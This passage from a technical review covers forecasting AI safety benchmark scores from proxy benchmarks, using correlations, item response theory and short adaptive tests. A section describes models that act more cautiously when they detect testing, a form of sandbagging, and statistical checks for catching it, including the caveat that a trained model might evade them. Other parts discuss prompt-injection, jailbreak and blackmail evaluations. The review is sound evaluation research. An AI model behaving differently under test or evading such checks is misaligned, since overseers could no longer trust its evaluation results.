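HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities have a correlation of 0.89, the value used in the earlier worked example. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The last two columns of the table follow from the published correlations and the formula for residual variance.

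| Untested benchmark | Proxy | Correlation | Variance explained | Residual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | 0.89 | 79% | 0.46 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench or SORRY-Bench | −0.67 to −0.77 | 45–59% | 0.64–0.74 |
| Health-ORSC | AdvBench | 0.58 | 34% | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | AHB | −0.56 | 31% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 | 27% | 0.85 |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores predict each other well, and either gives a useful rough forecast of over-refusal, as measured by OR-Bench-Hard. Using both barely improves that forecast, since the better of the two explains 59.3% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard scores and the pair explains 59.4%.

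AdvBench is a poor substitute for Health-ORSC, since it narrows the range of likely results by less than a fifth. Even that may be too optimistic, because these are the only two benchmarks in the suite scored by text matching, and some of their correlation may come from the scoring method. If so, replacing the scorer would weaken the correlation.

The truthfulness and refusal-strictness factors are nearly uncorrelated (0.01), but individual benchmarks from the two factors can still be correlated. TruthfulQA's correlation with AHB, a refusal benchmark, is −0.56, slightly stronger than its correlation with Do-Not-Answer, the other benchmark in the truthfulness factor. If AHB and Do-Not-Answer were uncorrelated, together they would explain 58% of the variance in TruthfulQA. A forecaster should therefore choose proxies using the full table of correlations rather than by factor.

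An overall safety score is harder to predict if strictness raises some of the benchmark scores it averages and lowers others. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the ranking of held-out models predicted from 25 well-chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with their actual ranking. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96.

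These percentages don't account for uncertainty in the correlations. For 134 independent models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.58 would run from 0.46 to 0.68. But five developers supplied 100 of the original 192 models, including 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. If the 134 models provided only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.76.

#### Capability scores as proxies

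A developer is more likely to have capability scores than safety scores for a new model. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applies a version of IRT that gives each model several abilities to 100 open models and 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. HarmBench has a correlation of only 0.32 with the reasoning dimension, so capability scores would explain about 10% of its variance.

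Some benchmarks with a safety label are much easier to predict this way. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, has a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning ability. The correlation is −0.89 for WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in building weapons and treats ignorance as the safe result. These figures are somewhat inflated because Ai2 estimated reasoning ability partly from the same answers, and they cover only models released by March 2025. Still, a forecaster with only capability scores has a reasonable chance of predicting what a model knows about weapons, but little chance of predicting which requests it will refuse.

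### From abilities back to scores

All the correlations from the eight-benchmark study describe estimated abilities, whereas developers publish percentages. To turn a predicted ability into a score, a forecaster has to average the IRT probabilities over the benchmark's items:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j(\theta).$$

This curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Suppose every item in a benchmark has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −3. Raising a model's ability from −2 to −1 then raises its score from 73% to 88%, but raising it from 0 to 1 raises the score only from 95% to 98%. The same error in predicted ability therefore causes a larger error in the predicted score of a weak model than in that of a strong one.

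Real benchmarks have this problem too. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the same two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. With such a benchmark, correlations between abilities could differ considerably from correlations between raw scores. Rankings are less affected by the choice between the two, because abilities and scores ordered the models almost identically on all six benchmarks, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

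### Short versions of the tests

If earlier models have already taken the target benchmark, a tester can run a small part of it on the new model. IRT helps to choose the items. The information that item $j$ gives about a model of ability $\theta$ is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(\theta)\bigr),$$

which is largest for items that discriminate sharply and that the model is about as likely to pass as to fail. A fixed short test uses items that are informative over the whole range of abilities. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after each response and picks the most informative remaining item.

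Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor. Together they use less than 2% of the suite.

| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

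The study's blog post describes these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation. Errors that small would give almost perfect rankings, so the actual errors are more likely four to seven percentage points on the score scale.

On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, estimates from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18–34% less error than estimates from ten random items, and they recovered the rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Using so few items cuts the cost of running each benchmark by 97–99%. The advantage over random selection fades as items are added, and with 50 items random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues found savings of 80–99.9% on most of their benchmarks, but on HarmBench random items did as well as chosen ones.

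Ten items from the target benchmark appear to predict a model's score on it better than a complete run of the best proxy does. Scores on HarmBench's 296 items have a correlation of 0.89 with SORRY-Bench and at most 0.77 in absolute value with OR-Bench-Hard. The comparison is rough because it sets rank correlations beside ordinary ones. It also assumes that many earlier models have been tested on the whole target benchmark, since those results are needed to estimate the difficulty of its items.

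### Random splits and new families

To test the short versions, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models 20 times, using 75% to choose and calibrate the items and 25% to measure the errors. Because the collection includes 36 Qwen models, a held-out Qwen model would almost always have close relatives in the calibration set. The study has no split by family in its main results or appendices. Spagliardi and colleagues also held out models at random, and warn that item difficulties and discriminations are specific to the models tested.

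The closest evidence on new model families comes mostly from capability benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues held out one family at a time and predicted full scores from 10% of the questions. Their own method's error stayed at 1.9 points, while an IRT-based method's error rose from 2.3 to 2.6. These results are encouraging, but both methods did worse on more capable models. When they were calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, the error of Bowyer and colleagues' method rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points and the IRT-based method's from 2.4 to 4.3. A plain average over random questions had an error of 3.8.

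Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, made the same kind of split on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per new model. The error of a regression on random questions rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points. Another method did better. It predicts the new model's results on the unasked questions from older models' answers, then corrects the prediction by its average error on the questions asked. Its error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for a plain average of the new model's scores on a random sample. But with 100 random questions, the plain average's error fell to 3.1 points, so a tester who can ask more questions may not need the older models.

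In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) calibrated short tests on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then used them to rank one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. They measured accuracy with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A fixed set of items ranked the models perfectly on five of nine combinations of data set and scoring method. On TruthfulQA, it put more pairs in the wrong order than the right one, with τ values of −0.27 and −0.33 for the two scoring methods, while adaptive tests scored 0.57 and 0.87. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but nothing in the fixed test's results showed that its ranking was wrong. The 25-item truthfulness test could fail in the same way on a new developer's model.

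### Models that behave differently when tested

Sandbagging usually means a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model might also act more safely during a test than in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this second behavior by telling models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every HarmBench item, some only for the harm category where they were weakest, and some only for items with a trigger phrase.

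IRT offers a way to look for such behaviour without knowing what the model normally does. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of responses, even if its total score is ordinary. The usual measure starts from the log-probability of the whole pattern at the model's estimated ability,

$$\ell = \sum_j \left[x_j \log P_j + (1 - x_j)\log(1 - P_j)\right],$$

then subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the pattern fits poorly. The authors set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction.

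The check caught 90% of the models that were cautious only in their weakest category and 97% of those that responded to a trigger. It caught at least 80% with each of three wordings of the instruction. But it caught only 35% of the models that were cautious in every category, because they looked like ordinary models with higher ability.

Cautious behaviour on every item would also mislead a forecaster most. It raised the estimated HarmBench ability by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. If abilities have a standard deviation of about 1, a forecaster who uses HarmBench to predict SORRY-Bench would overestimate a uniformly cautious model by about 1.5 standard deviations, more than three times the residual standard deviation. The overestimate for a selectively cautious model would be only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but it could still be serious if the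 target test concentrated on the category where caution had hidden the model's weakness.

This assumes that the model recognizes the proxy as a test but behaves normally on the target. If it acts cautiously on both, the forecast may match the test result, but neither would describe the model's behavior in ordinary use. The correlations can't distinguish these cases because they come from models that the paper assumes behaved the same way throughout.

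A second check compares the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. It caught 84% of the uniformly cautious models, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of all three kinds. But a newly trained model has no earlier estimate, and its predecessor's is a weak substitute because ordinary safety training also changes ability. If one model in twenty were selectively cautious and the first check caught 90% of them, about two thirds of the models it flagged would be false alarms.

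The experiment ran each combination of wording and condition about ten times, always with instructions in a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a model trained to evade the checks might escape them.

Forecasts can also go wrong when a model changes between tests. In the stored responses, one model accessed through an online service gave different results on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items two months later, compared with about 2% expected from repeated runs. The service had probably changed the model or its settings without changing the name. A forecaster who combined proxy scores from before and after the change would put two different systems in one row of the score matrix.

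## Thirty-nine safety benchmarks grouped by what they claim to measure

A tester who needs a proxy for a refusal benchmark would naturally pick another refusal benchmark, and this works for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. To check whether tests of the same named concept generally rank models alike, Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models.

The study labels each benchmark by concept, based on the paper that introduced it or on HELM's categories. Four concepts cover capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven cover safety: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection (recognizing harmful text), ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. The study counts 39 of the 56 benchmarks as safety benchmarks. It then drops four on which the best models barely beat the median one and four whose scores depended on how models formatted their answers, which leaves 48, including 31 safety benchmarks.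 The count of 39 looks a few too high, because it implies that all eight dropped benchmarks measured safety, when most measured skills such as logic and reading.

Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation across models for each pair of benchmarks, then averaged the correlations by concept. They estimated the uncertainty of each average by resampling whole model families, which treats the 31 families, rather than the 53 models, as the independent observations.

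### Agreement within a concept

Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Among tests of refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. A proxy chosen only by its label could therefore provide no information about the target, or correlate with it in the opposite direction from the one the tester expects.

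Excluding summarization, capability tests with different labels correlated as strongly on average as those with the same label. A forecaster can therefore estimate a missing reasoning score almost as well from knowledge scores as from other reasoning scores. For a missing safety score, however, the forecaster has to look up how strongly that specific test correlates with each test used to predict it.

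Desai and colleagues also compared answers to individual items, using a simpler form of item response theory in which all items discriminate equally. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted them twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

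| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small partly because both versions estimate how hard each item is, which already predicts many answers. The paper's intervals around the gains are very narrow, but they come from resampling items and so omit the uncertainty from having only 53 models. By this measure, refusal tests are almost as consistent with one another as reasoning tests are.

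Refusal scores may still help predict over-refusal, even though the gain was only 0.062. A single ability can't represent two tests that move in opposite directions unless the scores on one are reversed first. Cokriging can use the negative correlation between the two kinds of test, which averaged −0.42. But that correlation explains only 18% of the variance, well below the 45–59% for the pairs in the eight-benchmark study.

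Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because a safety concept may cover several distinct behaviours, as Desai and colleagues note. The earlier study found three factors behind only eight benchmarks, which fits this explanation. Whether the weak agreement comes from bad tests or distinct behaviours makes little difference for prediction.

### Bias tests that follow reasoning and knowledge

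As Ai2 also found, some safety benchmarks behave more like capability tests. BBQ accuracy is labeled a bias measure, but it correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The difference in average absolute correlation is 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In a typical BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer John because it has a stereotype about men or because it reasons poorly.

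In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, models predict from someone's age, education, sex and race whether they earn more than $50,000. The test penalizes differences in predictions between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may produce larger differences, which would explain why this test correlates more strongly with knowledge tests than with other bias tests.

BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers publish. It was the only one Desai and colleagues found for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A forecaster who used it to predict the result of another bias test would mostly be predicting from reasoning ability.

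### Shared formats and shared judges

Two tests can also correlate because they score answers in the same way. To measure this, Desai and colleagues regressed the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text matched to a key, and free text graded by an AI judge. Shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they counted only two formats, AI-judged and everything else, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

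These figures probably overstate the effect of AI judges, because format and concept overlap heavily. All the judged tests are refusal tests, and all but one of the refusal tests are judged, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of the judge from the ordinary difference between refusal and capability. The one unjudged refusal test, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, groups with other multiple-choice tests and has a correlation of 0.50 with puzzles from a law school entrance exam. This suggests that format affects the correlations, though the evidence comes from a single test.

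The bias benchmarks provide cleaner evidence because several of them score gender and race separately. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same target from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the second average is at most 0.28. A benchmark's race score is therefore a good predictor of its own gender score but a very poor predictor of race scores on other benchmarks.

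*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with a single set of questions. Among chat models, TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.81 with general capability when the models picked from a list of answers, and 0.33 when the models wrote their own answers and an AI judge graded only whether they were true.

A shared judge can inflate the correlation between two tests and mislead a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the variance in each test's scores comes from the models' behaviour and 30% from the judge's habits, such as marking long, hedged answers as refusals. If the behaviours have a correlation of 0.30, the scores have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 = 0.51. If the new model's target test then uses a different judge with unrelated habits, the correlation falls to 0.21. A forecaster who still assumes 0.51 would do better to guess the average,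 because the actual correlation is less than half the assumed one.

Desai and colleagues checked their results by replacing the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks. The results barely changed, so they don't depend on Qwen in particular. For example, the average correlation between refusal and over-refusal went from −0.42 to −0.48. But the four benchmarks still shared a judge, so the check doesn't measure how much of their correlation comes from sharing one. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and WildGuard each use a different judge, so agreement among those three can't come from a single judge's quirks.

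If two proxies have similar correlations with the target, a tester who wants to learn about behaviour should therefore prefer the one whose format and judge differ from the target's. If the aim is only to predict the published score, a shared judge helps as long as both tests keep it. The linear model of coregionalization can represent the effects of behaviour and judge separately by giving each judge its own hidden function, with weights only on the tests that judge grades. Estimating those weights requires tests of the same behaviour in several formats, which the refusal benchmarks mostly lack.

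*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found similar links between capability benchmarks, using answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Items from different benchmarks remained correlated even after allowing for general ability. Flexible statistical models could still fit well after items were shuffled randomly between benchmarks, so which benchmark an item belongs to explains only part of the remaining correlation.

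### One benchmark, two sets of results

A score can also change with the testing setup. Desai and colleagues compared their results with HELM's for three models and fourteen benchmarks that the two collections share. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four.

With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so both averages are rough. The lower one is also partly due to selection, because Desai and colleagues chose those four benchmarks because their model rankings differed from HELM's. One cause of the differences is that HELM shows models a few solved examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues showed none. Another is that their instructions for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions need a two-word answer. Of the 53 models, 47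 got all 52 of those questions wrong.

All four benchmarks test capability, but safety scores can have the same problem. A score matrix built from public sources may put results from different prompts and answer limits in one column. A forecaster can give each setup its own column or, if there are too few models to estimate another set of correlations, treat the difference as extra test noise.

### Models before and after October 2024

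Desai and colleagues also split the models by release date and repeated their analyses on each half, which tests whether patterns among older models hold for newer ones.

| Result | Before October 2024 (27 models) | October 2024 onward (26 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation within capability concepts minus that within safety concepts | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average correlation of refusal with over-refusal | −0.51 | −0.30 |
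| Format coefficient minus concept coefficient (judged tests against all others) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Average correlation within one bias benchmark minus that between benchmarks with the same target | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning minus that with bias | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Eight of the paper's nine main results held in both halves. The ninth, that an over-refusal benchmark resembles other over-refusal tests more than it does capability tests, kept its direction but was no longer statistically clear with so few models.

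This is encouraging, but a forecaster needs the sizes of the correlations as well as their directions. Suppose a forecaster estimated the correlation of −0.51 between refusal and over-refusal from the older models and used it to predict scores for the newer ones. Treating the average correlations as those of a single pair of benchmarks, the forecaster would expect an error variance of 0.74, but the actual one would be 0.95. The prediction would reduce error variance by only 5% compared with guessing the mean score, instead of the expected 26%.

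The difference between −0.51 and −0.30 could be chance. With groups of this size, a difference this large for one pair of tests is less than one standard error, even before allowing for the similarity of models within families. So the check neither shows that this correlation weakened nor rules out a change large enough to make a forecast inaccurate.

The average correlation can also stay the same while individual pairs change. If one pair's correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the average doesn't move, but forecasts based on either pair would be wrong. The paper reports only summary figures for the two halves, but it releases the scores, so anyone could compare individual pairs. The split is also by period, so models from one family can appear in both halves. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, is in the older half and o1 is in the newer one. Predicting the scores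 of a new developer's first model would be a harder test.

### Correlations that come from capability

The idea that safety scores may mostly follow capability received wide attention in 2024, when Ren and colleagues introduced the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They calculated a capability score for each model from the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks, which explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then measured each safety benchmark's correlation with that score, orienting the safety results so that higher meant safer.

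About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement in everyday situations. Jailbreak resistance had weak to moderate negative correlations, from −0.28 to −0.43. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, had a correlation of −0.67, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse. Training compute predicted some safety scores just as well, with correlations of 0.82 for ETHICS and 0.83 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA. For these two tests, a forecaster who knew the training compute would gain little from having twelve benchmark scores instead.

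If two safety tests are correlated only through capability, their correlation is the product of their correlations with capability. For ETHICS and TruthfulQA, that would be 0.82 × 0.81, or about 0.67, which makes either look like a useful proxy for the other. If developers then start training for truthfulness separately and TruthfulQA's correlation with capability drops to 0.30, the correlation between the two tests falls to 0.25. Predicting one score from the other with the old correlation would then give an actual error variance of 1.12, twice the calculated 0.56 and worse than guessing the average.

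A forecaster can look for this weakness in advance by calculating the correlation that remains at a fixed level of capability $C$:

$$r_{AT\cdot C} = \frac{r_{AT} - r_{AC}\,r_{TC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{TC}^2)}}.$$

In the invented case the result is zero, so the proxy is no better than a capability score. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench should do much better. Ai2 found a correlation of 0.32 between HarmBench and reasoning. If SORRY-Bench's correlation with reasoning is similar, adjusting for reasoning lowers the correlation between the two benchmarks only from 0.89 to 0.88. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability but suggest doing so in future work.

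#### How training changes the correlation

Ren and colleagues analysed base models, which are trained only to continue text, separately from chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions and often to refuse harmful requests. The last two columns below show what would happen if a forecaster learned each correlation from base models and used it on chat models. The calculations treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations and standardize the scores within each group.

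| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability, base | Correlation with capability, chat | Calculated error variance | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | −0.91 | −0.89 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | −0.66 | −0.18 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −0.79 | −0.31 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| CyberSecEval 2, refusing to help with cyberattacks | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

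The correlations held from base to chat models for the two tests of knowledge but not for the three tests of refusal. With 27 base and 26 chat models, each of the three differences is only two to three standard errors, and many of the chat models are versions of the base ones. The direction of the differences makes sense, though, because a more capable base model gives more competent help with a harmful request, while a chat model's willingness to help also depends on how its developer trained it.

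Hardy and colleagues found a comparable split among capability benchmarks. General ability rose steadily with model size, but the part of instruction-following that general ability didn't explain depended almost entirely on tuning. Instruction-tuned models also tended to score higher on the part specific to MATH and lower on the part specific to MuSR, although the MuSR effect was less stable. These opposite effects may help explain why Sha and Zhao found a negative correlation between the two benchmarks in one group of models on the same leaderboard.

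WMDP's correlation with capability may be less durable than the table suggests. In Desai and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. Refusals count as wrong answers, so the model could have scored at most about 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A forecast based on capability would have been much higher. Most models had not changed in this way, and tests in the unsafe behaviour group, which includes WMDP, still had strong negative correlations with capability across the 53 models.

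#### The reply to the objection

These correlations only describe how developers built models up to 2024. More capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from that training. If developers removed knowledge of weapons from their best models, WMDP's correlation could change sign.

Ren and colleagues accept much of this. In the conference version of their paper, they write that the correlations depend on the models and benchmarks chosen. They treat base models, chat models and models with future safety methods as classes that need separate analysis, and elsewhere they advise researchers to reassess the correlations regularly as training changes. They also want new safety methods to raise the correlation between safety and capability, so that safety improves as models become more capable.

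That reply suits their purpose of deciding which safety problems need research because greater capability won't solve them, but it helps a forecaster less. The first model trained with a new safety method belongs to a class with no past results, so a forecaster has nothing to reassess until someone has run the target test on several such models.

The signs of published correlations also need checking. For chat models, the two versions of the paper report correlations of −0.46 and +0.46 between capability and a measure of power-seeking in text-based games, probably because they use opposite scoring directions. A forecaster who used the wrong sign would predict that safer models are more dangerous.

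## Safety benchmarks for AI agents

An AI agent works through a task by taking actions, such as sending email, running code or moving money. Developers would most like to predict the results of agent tests, which are expensive to run. These tests are also new. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour, only two of them from 2023.

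Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one such benchmark in place of another. They ran four tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Scoring method | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Read 571 records of agents at work and say which are unsafe | Comparison with the benchmark's own labels | 21 |
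| InjecAgent | Use tools whose output contains an attacker's instructions, without obeying them | Fixed rules | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Avoid carrying out harmful tasks that take several steps | AI judge | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Do ordinary work in a simulated workplace and ignore planted instructions | State of the simulated workplace | 5 |

InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test resistance to planted instructions, known as prompt injection, so we would expect these two to agree most. Unfortunately, five models are too few to tell. The correlations between the other three tests were weak:

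| Pair | Models | Rank correlation | Range when one developer is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The R-Judge score is specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as harmless. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, cokriging from R-Judge and InjecAgent together explains only 12% of the variance in AgentHarm. The residual standard deviation is 0.94 of the original, so a developer who ran both tests could predict the AgentHarm result only slightly better than before.

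Wang and colleagues split each test's items at random into two halves. The model rankings from the two halves were almost identical, with corrected correlations of at least 0.96, so a shortage of test items doesn't explain the disagreement. They ran each model only once, though, so they couldn't measure how much a score varies from run to run.

### A correlation from seven models

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between R-Judge and AgentHarm across 18 models. When they had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which could have been explained by models that rarely raise false alarms also being permissive when a user asks for something harmful.

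A forecaster who trusted the early result would have made some bad predictions. Wang and colleagues don't name the first seven models, so the example below combines the correlation of −0.64 with the means and standard deviations of all 18 models. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | Predicted AgentHarm score | Actual AgentHarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
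| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Nova Lite | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

The prediction for Llama 3.1 8B is good, but the forecaster would have advised against o3-mini and Nova Lite, which were among the five safest models on AgentHarm. It would also have predicted that Mistral Large, which tied for last place, was safer than average. The typical (root mean square) error over all 18 models is 0.22, which is higher than both the 0.20 from guessing the average every time and the 0.15 the forecaster would have expected from the residual variance.

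With seven models, the usual confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.22, which would have been a warning that the estimate was unreliable. Wang and colleagues also repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random. In a quarter of the draws, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative, which is about as often as would happen by chance with two unrelated benchmarks.

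Eighteen models are too few to show that the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores is zero. The interval around the estimate of +0.02 runs from −0.45 to +0.48, even before allowing for similarities within model families. For now, a forecaster has no good reason to give R-Judge any weight in predicting AgentHarm scores.

Other early correlations shrank in the same way. R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models but only 0.16 across 20. A forecaster who relied on a correlation of 0.85 would calculate an error variance of 0.28, but if the correlation is really 0.16, the error variance is 1.45. The confidence interval would also have been misleading here, since for nine independent models it runs from 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16.

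Wang and colleagues also tested how often models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. After adjusting for knowledge, R-Judge specificity correlated with this rate at +0.41 across 18 models and +0.23 across 25. Knowledge correlated with it at −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, but the uncertainty is large enough that the change in the knowledge correlation could be due to chance.

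Selection is probably part of the reason. Researchers follow up correlations that look striking, and in a small group of models, a striking correlation is often partly due to chance. Searching dozens of benchmarks for the best proxy also tends to pick out these chance correlations.

### One run, several scores

Two scores computed from the same answers can also differ in how predictable they are. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a knowledge test, so MMLU accounts for over half of the variance in F1. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe, had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU, so MMLU accounts for under 3% of its variance.

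F1 is easier to predict, but it can be misleading. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A developer who wants to know whether a model will raise false alarms should predict specificity, even though the prediction will be much less certain.

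InjecAgent scores depend on how the tester treats answers in the wrong format. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every invalid answer counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. o3-mini always gave a valid answer, so its score is 87% under any rule. Two laboratories could therefore publish different InjecAgent scores for the same weak model, so a forecaster needs to know which rule produced each entry in the score matrix.

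### Harmful requests in chat and in agent tasks

AgentHarm has one useful proxy, a chat test rather than an agent test. Wang and colleagues took 50 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and put each into three published jailbreak templates. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores, the correlation between AgentHarm and resistance to these jailbreaks is the 0.72 mentioned earlier. The same correlation was −0.11 for R-Judge and +0.21 for InjecAgent.

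This makes sense because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure how far a model complies with harmful requests, while R-Judge measures whether a model can recognize risks in another agent's actions and InjecAgent measures whether a third party can take control of the model. The behaviour a test scores seems to matter more here than whether the model is acting as an agent.

A correlation of 0.72 would explain 52% of the variance that knowledge leaves unexplained, but the interval of 0.17 to 0.97 corresponds to a share between 3% and 94%. The jailbreak test is probably a better proxy than either agent test, though we don't know how much better.

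The choice of jailbreaks also matters. Half of the 22 models refused every request in one jailbreak template, so that template alone couldn't distinguish between them, and its correlation with AgentHarm was only 0.50. No model had a perfect score when results were averaged over three templates.

AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. This may have raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest AgentHarm score and one of the lowest GPQA scores. But incompetence probably doesn't explain the correlation between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak resistance. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the share of tasks that each model refused, the correlation fell only to 0.67. A general tendency to refuse probably doesn't explain the correlation either, because AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how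 often models refused harmless requests.

A bigger concern is that two models had no usable AgentHarm score. Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of scores for them, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both had scored 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

### Twelve models and four rankings

Li and colleagues had already compared agent benchmarks on a smaller group, running twelve models on four tests. These include InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and the full set covers misuse by the user, prompt injection, and pursuing a goal in ways that break rules. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which works on ranks. For $m$ tests and $n$ models, add up each model's ranks and let $S$ be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. Then

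$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}.$$

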